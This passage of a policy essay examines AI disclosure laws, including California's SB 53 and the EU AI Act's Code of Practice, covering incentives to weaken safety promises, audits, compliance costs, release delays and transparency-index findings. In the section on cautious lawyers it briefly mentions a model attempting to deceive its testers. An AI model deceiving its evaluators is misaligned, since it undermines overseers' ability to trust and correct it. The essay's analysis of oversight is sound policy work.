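| Safety | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Accountability | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Governance | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 5 | 2 | — |
| Data stewardship | — | 0 | 1 |

The high scores come from Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which it describes as the unedited output of Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by one of the companies the bill would regulate. It used this formula:

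score = 5 × (0.40 × obligations + 0.30 × enforcement + 0.20 × definition + 0.10 × keywords)

The first two terms measure whether the bill contains enforceable duties and explicit means of enforcing them, and the last two measure how closely its text matches the principle's definition. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a bill with 1 on the first two terms and 0 on the last two would score 3.5, which rounds up to 4. The formula doesn't distinguish a duty to publish a safety plan from a duty to have a good one.

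The drop in the accountability score is justified, since the draft required independent audits and the final law does not. The drop in the safety score is harder to explain. The law lost points in the later analysis for not prohibiting deployment, but the provisions listed for the draft included no such prohibition either, so most of that drop must come from a change in the scoring standard. The scores are therefore a poor measure of risk. The analysis is more useful as a list of what SB 53 leaves out, including the independent audits, dedicated regulator and power to stop a release that were in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed.

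### Why a binding promise may be a weaker one

SB 53 makes developers keep the promises in their published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law lets a company state, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company can also drop an earlier promise by publishing a new version of its framework.

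Vague wording has much the same effect but is harder to notice. A developer that promises to withhold any model scoring above 20 per cent on a named test will clearly break that promise if it releases one that scores 30. If it promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards where warranted", it's hard to say what would count as a violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that discretionary language limits what anyone can enforce.

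The incentive grows with the penalty. Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that it will want to break a particular promise next year, and a 50 per cent chance that the authorities would prove the violation if it did. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, keeping the promise in the framework has an expected cost of $50,000 (0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million), which is trivial for a firm of this size. If the maximum were $600 million, closer to the EU's scale, the expected cost would be $30 million, and the company's lawyers would probably want the promise removed.

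Higher fines could therefore backfire in a law like California's, because companies would make fewer promises even as they kept the ones they made. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting minimum requirements that apply regardless of what companies promise. The Code of Practice partly does this by prescribing what a framework must contain, and the Act's own duties apply even to developers that refuse to sign the Code.

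There is also evidence that a published promise can change conduct without a large fine. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety framework, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company made its models more resistant to jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses than it would have without such a policy. The work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and the published goal helped secure it. Karnofsky works for Anthropic, so his account isn't neutral, but he also says he isn't sure the goal deserved all the effort it received. If he is right about the effect, at least one framework changed what a company did even before California made such documents binding.

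He also warns from experience that precise promises can fail, because people who consider a rigid commitment unreasonable may meet its letter and ignore its spirit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise accepts that flexible language may be appropriate while nobody knows which safety practices work best. Precise promises are easier to enforce than vague ones, but they could make developers waste effort on the wrong test for years.

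### Thresholds, redactions and reassurance

A developer that writes its own framework also chooses the thresholds for stronger safeguards, and usually decides whether a model has reached them. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic recognized that its earlier policy gave it an incentive against declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A law that enforces such a policy could strengthen this incentive, because a company doesn't break its promise if it concludes that the model fell just short of the threshold.

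Outsiders may struggle to judge that conclusion because part of the evidence is missing. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must justify each redaction, but a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains instructions for an attack or an embarrassing test result. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This should deter outright lies more than selective disclosure. In Europe the AI Office receives the unredacted framework, so redaction mainly limits what everyone else can check.

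A polished report could do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have asked questions. A hospital that would have insisted on its own tests of a model's security might not do so after seeing a long report full of charts. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* says that a law like SB 53 would not have prevented Chernobyl but would have created an appearance of oversight. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) cites studies of AI ethics charters which found that voluntary commitments can look like accountability without creating any enforceable duty. Those studies support the worry about appearances, but they don't show that customers or officials became less careful. Legally binding reports also differ from charters because somebody can be punished for a false report.

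### Whether anyone can see a weak promise

Supporters of disclosure can answer much of this well by pointing out that a weak promise is public. Journalists can quote it, competitors can mock it and legislators can use it to argue for a stricter law. A company that published "we do essentially nothing" would draw criticism that it could have avoided before these laws by publishing nothing.

This reply works better against a developer that openly refuses than against one that gradually retreats from its commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked individual commitments across successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. For eight of the revisions, the developer had published some account of what changed, but not a full marked-up text. Those accounts did not specify about 64 per cent of the 392 significant changes, and for 30 per cent of the changes they did not even mention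 the type of commitment involved. They failed to specify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

These figures depend on many judgements about what counts as significant. AI models did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. When Zhu counted changed sections rather than individual commitments, the main figure fell from 64 to 49 per cent. But the study also supports the reply in one respect, because the old and new texts were public, or at least retrievable, so an outsider could find the changes the companies had failed to mention.

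Current laws don't require companies to make changes to their frameworks easy to assess. California requires a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can meet either requirement with a few general sentences. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, and it is one way better disclosure rules could fix some of the problems critics blame on disclosure itself.

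### Audits, minimum standards and approval

Most critics nevertheless want someone other than the developer to check its claims. The mildest proposal is a mandatory independent audit, in which outside specialists examine the evidence behind a report and perhaps rerun some of the tests. By November 2025, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, legislators in states including Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills requiring such audits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks don't yet exist. Anthropic has said it can't have broader outside review because there are too few established auditors. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to use such auditors would encourage people to set up auditing organisations. A legal mandate would presumably provide more encouragement than a voluntary commitment.

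An audit can also become a formality. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a lenient auditor may get more work. A company with a weak framework can pass if the auditor checks only whether it followed that framework. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) offers a partial remedy for the first problem. It asserts that most teams treat compliance as documentation, separate from the code that trains the model, and proposes software that records evidence during training. That would leave less room to change the account afterwards, but it wouldn't show whether the company had run the right tests.

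To address weak frameworks, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal agency with the power to set and update minimum standards, drawing on the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments. It also wants officials to have emergency powers, because SB 53 doesn't require a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a deployed model to do anything about it. This objection is much weaker in the EU, where the rules include duties to act as well as to disclose. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describes the Code as the first major effort to turn high-level safety principles into enforceable measures, but warns that its success depends on political will and institutional capacity.

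Under the most demanding proposal, a developer could release a model only after convincing an independent body that it met a safety standard. The argument for this rests partly on competition. Anthropic now says that some safeguards make sense only if other companies adopt them too, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. A transparency law might require Anthropic to describe this problem but would not resolve it. A rule that held back every unsafe model would remove the commercial advantage of releasing one first, at least among the companies subject to the rule.

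A power to refuse approval could make audits more effective. Suppose, for illustration, that auditors ensure the authorities hear about 90 per cent of serious hazards and recognise 80 per cent of those. If officials then act in time on half of the hazards they recognise, and 60 per cent of the fixes work, the system removes about 22 per cent of hazards (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6). If officials instead refuse approval whenever they recognise a hazard, they keep 72 per cent off the market (0.9 × 0.8), because protection no longer depends on a timely and successful fix. But this assumes that officials are always willing to refuse, and it ignores both the safe models they would block by mistake and any danger from models a company uses only internally.

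Defenders of disclosure answer that governments aren't ready to write these standards or judge these applications. An approval body with poor tests would be worse than a weak transparency law in one respect, because it would give dangerous models official approval. Requiring reports first lets regulators learn which tests are informative and gives specialists practice in reading the reports. Companies' safety policies are a precedent. Karnofsky says one of their original aims was to try out practices that regulation could later adopt, and Williams and Freund note that they became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Americans for Responsible Innovation relies on the same process when it proposes basing standards on industry practice. The two sides differ mainly over whether there is time to require reports first and set standards later.

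### Telling theatre from a slow start

A law could look like theatre in its first year simply because it's new. Christoph (2026) expected in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance* that developers would begin preparing their first Model Reports under the Code only in spring 2026, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers that August. Uuk says in *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act* that we will know whether the EU's rules are enough only when the Commission has to use those powers. It's fair to say that it's too early to judge, but a defender of the law could say so every year, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as progress.

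Successive reports on the same developer's models should provide some of the earliest evidence of whether disclosure is off to a slow start or is theatre. If it is a slow start, a regulator will ask why a test was so easy and the next report will contain a harder one, whereas in theatre the same tests will reappear with more explanation. Independent testers could also rerun a random sample of the reported results and measure how long it takes them to defeat each new model's safeguards. If that time stays at three hours for two years while the reports double in length, it would be hard to justify giving the disclosure rules more time.

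Release decisions reveal more but are harder to interpret. A developer that never delays a model may be ignoring bad results, or may not have had any. Regulators could learn more from cases where a model reached or nearly reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds, by asking what the company did next and whether it moved the threshold.

Even a real improvement might have another cause, such as a frightening incident or pressure from customers. A comparison with developers the law doesn't cover would help, though they tend to be smaller and make less capable models. The evidence would be stronger if a company changed a safeguard shortly after a regulator questioned it and internal records showed that the question was the reason.

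Serious incidents will be a harsher test of disclosure laws, because investigators can check what the developer wrote beforehand. If the company never looked for the hazard because no rule required it to, the law required the wrong information. If the company knew about the hazard and left it out of the report, verification failed. If the report included the hazard, officials will have to explain why nobody acted on it.

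## The case that the rules cost more than they return

Some critics, including Meta, several large European companies and the Trump administration, think disclosure laws already demand too much of AI developers, unlike those who want audits or licences. Even if such a law makes a disaster slightly less likely, it can be a net loss if it also delays useful products, takes staff away from better work and helps competitors it doesn't cover.

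### What compliance costs, and who pays

The Code of Practice contains no estimate of compliance costs. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code's only statement about cost is that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives figures for the cost of compliance, though it uses them to argue for stricter rules. For each model, it adds up the costs of extra internal testing, an outside evaluation, and documentation with a quality management system (internal procedures for making sure the company follows the rules). The testing estimate assumes a team of five working for at least three months at San Francisco salaries. The analysis then compares the total with the cost of the chips, staff and energy needed to build the model.

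| Operations used in training | Investment per model | Compliance cost per model | Compliance as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

These shares are probably too low. The investment figures include the full price of the chips, although a company can reuse them to train later models. Counting only a fifth of the hardware cost would cut the investment in the largest model to about €440 million and raise the compliance share to 0.32 per cent.

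The Future Society also estimated the cost of a June 2023 draft of the Act. It treated the result as an upper limit because that draft was the strictest version under negotiation. However, the draft's duties for these models did not include incident reporting or the Code's six-monthly updates to Model Reports. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be about 3 per cent of the reduced investment figure, so direct costs are a weak objection to applying the rules to the largest developers.

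Direct compliance costs are also small compared with the harm the laws are meant to prevent. If developers release 20 covered models a year and spend €1.4 million on compliance for each, the total is €28 million a year. The rules would then pay for themselves if they cut the annual chance of a €1 billion disaster by 2.8 percentage points, or of a €100 billion disaster by 0.028 percentage points. Critics can fairly reply that nobody has shown the rules reduce risk by even that much, and that the calculation leaves out all indirect costs.

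Small developers have a stronger complaint, because much of the cost is the same whatever the size of the model. The Future Society's figure of €360,000 for documentation and quality management would be 7 per cent of the budget for a €5 million model. However, about €330,000 of that pays for the quality management system, which is not among the Act's four basic duties. The documentation alone would cost €20,000 to €30,000, or roughly half a per cent of the budget.

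A small firm must also work out which duties apply to it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tools that claim to help with this and found that they tended to oversimplify or omit key obligations. A firm without a lawyer could waste money on unnecessary work or break the law by accident.

Some larger cost estimates are for a different part of the Act. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that compliance would cost about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. This estimate is of little use for judging the cost of the rules for general-purpose models.

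### Meta's refusal and the requests for delay

In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to "legal uncertainties for model developers" and to measures he said went far beyond the Act's scope (Kroet, 2025). InsideHook's *Meta Pushes Back Against the EU’s AI Code of Practice* adds that Kaplan cited business leaders who wanted a pause and argued that the Code would "throttle" AI development.

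Kaplan was right that the Code goes further than the Act. CSIS notes that the Act lets developers evaluate their own models, while the Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, defended outside evaluation, arguing that companies should not "grade their own homework". But the Code is voluntary, and a company can avoid its extra measures by not signing, so Kaplan's objection is a better reason to reject the Code than to reject the Act.

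The complaint about uncertainty is harder to assess, since refusing to sign can create uncertainty too. A signatory knows which measures the Commission accepts. Meta may have been particularly worried because it had made the parameters of many of its models public, and the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). A developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a duty to keep managing its risks may worry Meta more than a company that only sells online access. Not all large firms shared Meta's view. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company would probably sign, according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

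European companies also asked for more time. According to Catenaa's *Meta Won’t Sign EU AI Agreement Due To Add Of Uncertainities* (2025), the aircraft maker Airbus and ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, signed a letter asking the EU to delay the Code for two years. Such companies worry less about the cost of training a frontier model than about whether they can get one and what duties they will have when they use it. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, made a narrower request. He wanted to pause the high-risk provisions, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*

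The EU granted that narrower request. The Commission proposed amendments in late 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, and they took effect in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) lists the new starting dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

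Some scholars object less to the current burden than to how hard mistakes may be to correct. In the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, the researcher Trein says the EU built its framework before it fully understood the harms, and made it so heavy and politically fraught that it has proved difficult to adjust to new evidence. He prefers the American approach, in which one state can try a rule and others can copy it if it works. The 2026 amendments show that the EU can at least change its timetable. The general-purpose rules should be easier to revise than most, because the Commission can change the computing threshold and much of the detail is in a voluntary code.

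### Whether the AI Act keeps models out of Europe

A delayed release could cost far more than paperwork. If a model would earn its developer €5 million a day in Europe, a 71-day delay would postpone or lose €355 million in revenue, about 250 times The Future Society's highest estimate of compliance costs. European customers would also go without the model during that time. They might gain little safety, because a criminal outside Europe could still use the model to attack a European hospital.

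Companies often blame EU rules for late product releases. They most commonly cite the AI Act, data protection rules and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms (Euronews, 2026). The best evidence on which law is responsible comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Developers delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26 per cent in the EU.

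GovAI found 68 delays or non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law appeared to be the main regulatory barrier, particularly where it affected training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay or non-release, which weakens critics' argument that the Act is to blame in individual cases. Tao and colleagues, for example, say Meta withheld an advanced model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty in an environment shaped by the AI Act, but privacy law could have caused much of that uncertainty.

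The UK has similar data protection rules but no AI Act, so its figures help separate the effects of the two laws. If the Act had caused the entire difference between the EU and the UK, it would account for 4 of the 11 percentage points. GovAI instead attributes the difference mostly to the EU's more aggressive enforcement of data protection law and its slower guidance on how that law applies to language models. The comparison is imperfect because a company worried about the AI Act might delay its launch in both markets.

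The 71-day delay in the example is real. It affected the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which then ranked as the most capable model available. But the delay happened in 2024, before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and software developers in the EU got access to the model on the same day as Americans.

Early evidence doesn't suggest that developers are rushing to leave the EU. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a developer had delayed or withheld there. But its study has not gone through formal peer review, and the data end before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. Figueiredo (2026) notes the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

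Some models did reach only selected customers that year, but for other reasons. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos to reduce the risk of misuse, particularly in cybercrime, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. In June the American government ordered export controls that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

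Europe has no pre-release check (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*), so developers also have no official decision to wait for. A cautious company might still hold a model back until its Model Report is ready. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that were never released publicly, so withholding a model altogether may not free a company from the rules.

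### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Critics argue that disclosure can help competitors copy a developer's model and help attackers defeat its safeguards. The confidentiality and redaction rules address most of the concern about competitors, since a rival would have to steal the technical file or persuade an official to leak it.

The security objection is harder to dismiss because sharing sensitive documents can make theft, which people already worry about, more likely. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing its most sensitive safety documents to hackers. If it sends copies to a regulator with the same chance of a breach, and the two risks are independent, the yearly chance that the documents are stolen rises to almost 2 per cent (1 − 0.99²). A breach at the regulator could also expose several developers at once, which makes its files a more attractive target.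 Officials could reduce this risk by inspecting the most dangerous details on the developer's own computers instead of keeping copies.

### Safety staff and cautious lawyers

Critics also worry that safety researchers will spend their time filling in forms. The Future Society's estimate, a rough guide to the scale, assumes a team of two specialist testers and three operations and legal staff. On that basis, a company that released four models a year would need 60 person-months of work annually, equivalent to five full-time employees.

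If a company hires new people to do the work the law requires, its safety team loses nobody. If specialist testers are scarce, the company may have to move some from other projects. But testing a model for dangerous abilities is already safety work, so moving them does harm only if the required tests are less useful than their previous work. Testers can also be moved to less useful work without a law, as Karnofsky's doubts about one of Anthropic's voluntary goals suggest.

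Besides promising less, cautious companies could become less candid about their models. A developer might have frankly described its models' worst behaviour under the voluntary system, including an attempt to deceive testers. Once a misleading statement can bring a penalty, its lawyers may review every sentence and remove that description because it could attract questions. The public would then learn less than it did before.

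The Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks, which is evidence against a general retreat from disclosure. But a framework can grow longer while the reports on individual models become less frank. The better test is whether a developer describes failures in as much detail as it did before the law.

### Overlapping laws and rivals outside them

One serious incident could require reports to the EU, California, New York and Illinois, each with its own definitions and deadlines. A company would have to spend the first hours of an emergency working out whom to notify when it should be dealing with the emergency.

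The laws' main requirements overlap, so a developer can reuse much of its work across them. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all of them include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A common reporting form and shared definitions would remove some of the remaining duplication without removing any duty to disclose.

Competitors that the laws miss are a more serious problem for the American states. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent only $6 million on its R1 model, although the total development cost seems to have been much higher. New York's legislators planned to cover models made by distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one), but they removed this from the final law. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller models could become as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

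The EU's rules leave a smaller gap because they apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and because the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. A company can still avoid them by staying out of the European market. It probably gains little commercial advantage by doing so, since the direct costs of compliance are so low, but its models could cause harm that no European regulator heard about in advance. That risk is at least as good a reason to extend the laws as to repeal them.

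### A federal standard or self-regulation

The Trump administration prefers a single, light federal law. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a national framework that would override state laws it considers burdensome. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* reports that trade groups whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI praised the framework, but that Congress had already removed a provision overriding state AI laws from two bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other watchdogs objected that the framework would shield developers from liability and had no way to enforce the protections it described.

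A federal standard would end most of the duplication among American states, though not between the United States and Europe. Its effect on risk would depend on what it required. If Congress overrode the state laws without adopting comparable duties, companies would save money partly because they no longer had to disclose certain dangers. CSIS thinks the state laws could speed up federal legislation by showing which rules can win support.

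Self-regulation goes further by relying on companies' own commitments. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. California's law doesn't require an external auditor. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported at the signing, so a company could drop its auditor without being fined.

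Voluntary schemes can let a government test AI models itself, which a disclosure law does not. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements that let the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. A government tester could find a hazard that the developer had missed, and companies may cooperate more readily when they don't expect officials to use the results against them. But a developer has the most reason to withdraw when it expects a bad result. A legal duty to disclose would at least make such a result harder to hide, so the two approaches could work together.

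## Whether developers disclose what the law asks for

Outsiders can measure only what developers publish, and so far they have not published much. In January 2026, five months after the duties began, researchers looked for training summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. Safety frameworks are easier to find, but most commit the company to little. Several leading developers also became more secretive in 2025, before regulators could enforce any of these laws.

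### The baseline in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the best picture of disclosure around the time the duties took effect. It scores developers of "foundation models", roughly the AI Act's general-purpose models, on 100 indicators. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it makes enough information public. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

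The team contacted 23 companies in April 2025, and seven agreed to write a report on their flagship model. The team compiled reports for six others from public sources, using an AI agent to help search. Two people scored every indicator separately, agreed 89 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. Some of the increase came from new information, so an index with no legal force can apparently get companies to disclose more.

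In the table, a dash marks a missing score, and the last column gives each company's position on the Code of Practice in late 2025.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who wrote the 2025 report | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company | Signed |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company | Signed |
| AI21 Labs | — | 66 | Company | Not signed |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team | Signed |
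| Google | 47 | 41 | Company | Signed |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company | Signed |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company | Signed |
| DeepSeek | — | 32 | Index team | Not signed |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company | Not signed |
| Alibaba | — | 26 | Index team | Not signed |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team | Signed |
| Midjourney | — | 14 | Index team | Not signed |
| xAI | — | 14 | Index team | Safety chapter only |

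The average score was just under 41. (Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only the scores in the table produce their published average. The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba are calculated from the two companies' average and the indicators on which they differed.) IBM disclosed almost everything, including the estimated $10 million it spent on one of its Granite models. A model that cheap is unlikely to be among the most dangerous, so IBM's score gives little reassurance about the developers that the safety rules mainly target.

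Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, where they earned 15 per cent of the available points. They earned 25 per cent on how people use their models and 26 per cent on computing power. But they earned 69 per cent on both release practices and acceptable-use policies, probably because they need such documents to deal with customers anyway.

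For the purposes of the safety rules, the indicators on risk matter most. The index shows a steep drop from general descriptions to evidence:

| What the company made public | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Its protections against theft of the model | 8 |
| Thresholds for different levels of risk | 7 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
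| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests | 1 |

Wan and colleagues point out that good results on capability tests help sell a model, while publishing its risks could invite lawsuits. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results when they released their models; Google, Meta and xAI did not.

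A low score does not mean a company has broken the law, because the index counts only public information. A developer could give the AI Office a perfect technical file and still score 14. Some indicators, such as water consumption and the company's organisation chart, also have little to do with large-scale harm.

### How far disclosure fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025. Much of the fall comes from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The team also raised its standards. A company could once earn a point for loosely describing its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained the model to have.

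The set of companies also changed. For the eight companies in the table with scores for both years, the average fell from about 53 to 47, only a third of the headline drop. Even those scores aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they disclosed information the team could not have found. Mistral's 37-point fall must be partly due to this change.

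Still, changes in the scoring can't explain all of the decline, because some companies did disclose less. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but declined to in 2025, and it published much less about how it enforces its rules against misuse. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta, which scored highest in 2023, released Llama 4 without a technical report.

### What signing the Code reveals

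Wan and colleagues believe the Code of Practice had not yet affected the amount of transparency they measured. It came out midway through their work, and the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. They do think it had affected the content of some disclosures, such as Google's safety framework, which began to cover harmful manipulation after the Code had listed it as a systemic risk. The change closely matches the Code, though Google may have had other reasons for making it.

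Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index and helped lead the California Report, was also one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the Code. His interest in the Code's success makes the finding of no effect on the amount of transparency more credible, but it is also a reason for some caution about the team's prediction that the Act will improve disclosure of training data in later editions of the index.

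Euronews reported that 26 companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and IBM, were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, on 1 August 2025. The list also includes small firms such as Accexible, and the European Commission adds names as it confirms signatures. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so under the Commission's rules it cannot use the easier way of showing compliance on documentation and copyright.

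Signatories scored 11 points higher in the index than non-signatories, counting xAI as a signatory. This gap shouldn't be credited to the Code, because most of the information in the index predates the signatures. Leaving out IBM also cuts the gap to about four points. A signature is a promise about future conduct, and it seems to be a poor guide to how open a company already was. Mistral, the only company in the index based in the EU, signed every chapter and scored 18, while AI21 Labs signed nothing and scored 66.

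### The missing training summaries

The training summary is the best test of whether the Act has made companies publish something new. It is the only document the Act requires developers to publish, the requirement applies whether or not they signed the Code, and the Commission has supplied a template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries with search engines and AI tools, and by hand on developers' websites and model pages.

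The search found four of the legally required summaries, published by Hugging Face (which also runs the largest platform for sharing models), the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. A fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, resembled the template for these summaries, but Microsoft had not labelled it as one.

The researchers graded each document on 242 points, such as whether a field was complete, whether the answer was clear and how easy the document was to obtain. They combined these into one grade for transparency and another for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. The Swiss summary did best, with an A and an A+. The summaries from Hugging Face and Bria AI got at least a B+ on both measures, and SpeakLeash's got a B+ and a C+, partly because it referred readers to other documents for its data sources. Microsoft's document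 got a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

These grades measure how well a developer completed the template. The method did not involve inspecting the training data, so an A does not show that the answers are true. Bria AI also had an easier task because it reported using only licensed data, about which the template asks relatively little. One researcher scored the answers and another checked the scores, which is a weaker safeguard than two independent scores.

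The absence of the largest developers matters more than the grades. Some missing summaries are not yet due, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027. But Blankvoort and colleagues say many major providers had released updated models since the duty began. They cite reporting by the news outlet Euractiv that Google and OpenAI said they were still working to understand the requirements and that Mistral did not respond. By then the template had been public for almost six months, and a Swiss research initiative had completed it. Fear of copyright claims is a more likely obstacle than the difficulty of the form, although nobody has shown this.

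Blankvoort and colleagues may have missed a summary, since the Act does not require companies to publish them in one place. But a summary that specialists can't find is of little use to others. The search also took place before enforcement began, and the Commission has since sent requests to companies without a summary. The search therefore shows what large companies did when they had a legal duty but faced no immediate penalty.

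### The quality of the safety documents

Developers have been more willing to publish safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, following an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by SaferAI, scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

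Nuclear power has had decades to develop its procedures, so low marks against that standard are not surprising. But most companies also promise much less than the best existing practice in their own industry, which is harder to excuse. SaferAI found that a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

The gaps are in areas that matter for the laws. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has yet identified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, which other high-risk industries use. However, SaferAI scored only written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise.

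Frameworks have also tended to get weaker. In a study of unannounced revisions to such frameworks, Zhu found that 75 per cent of the changes traced between versions weakened or removed a commitment. The figure pools revisions from different dates, so it can't show whether the new laws slowed or sped up this trend. Counting published frameworks would miss much of what is happening, because the number can stay the same while the commitments get weaker.

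Sometimes readers can't see what changed. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with altered text under the same web address or version label. xAI gave no account of any of its four framework revisions. Anthropic does much better with its main safety policy, for which it publishes marked-up versions of changes, but changes to its separate Frontier Compliance Framework are harder to track. That framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them, so readers can't check the changelog's account.

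No study seems to have assessed the Model Reports that developers send to the AI Office under the Code, partly because the full reports are confidential. The Office could publish how many reports it received, how many arrived on time and how many it sent back as inadequate without revealing confidential information. Until it does, outsiders have to judge this part of the Code from whatever summaries companies publish.

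### What smaller developers write

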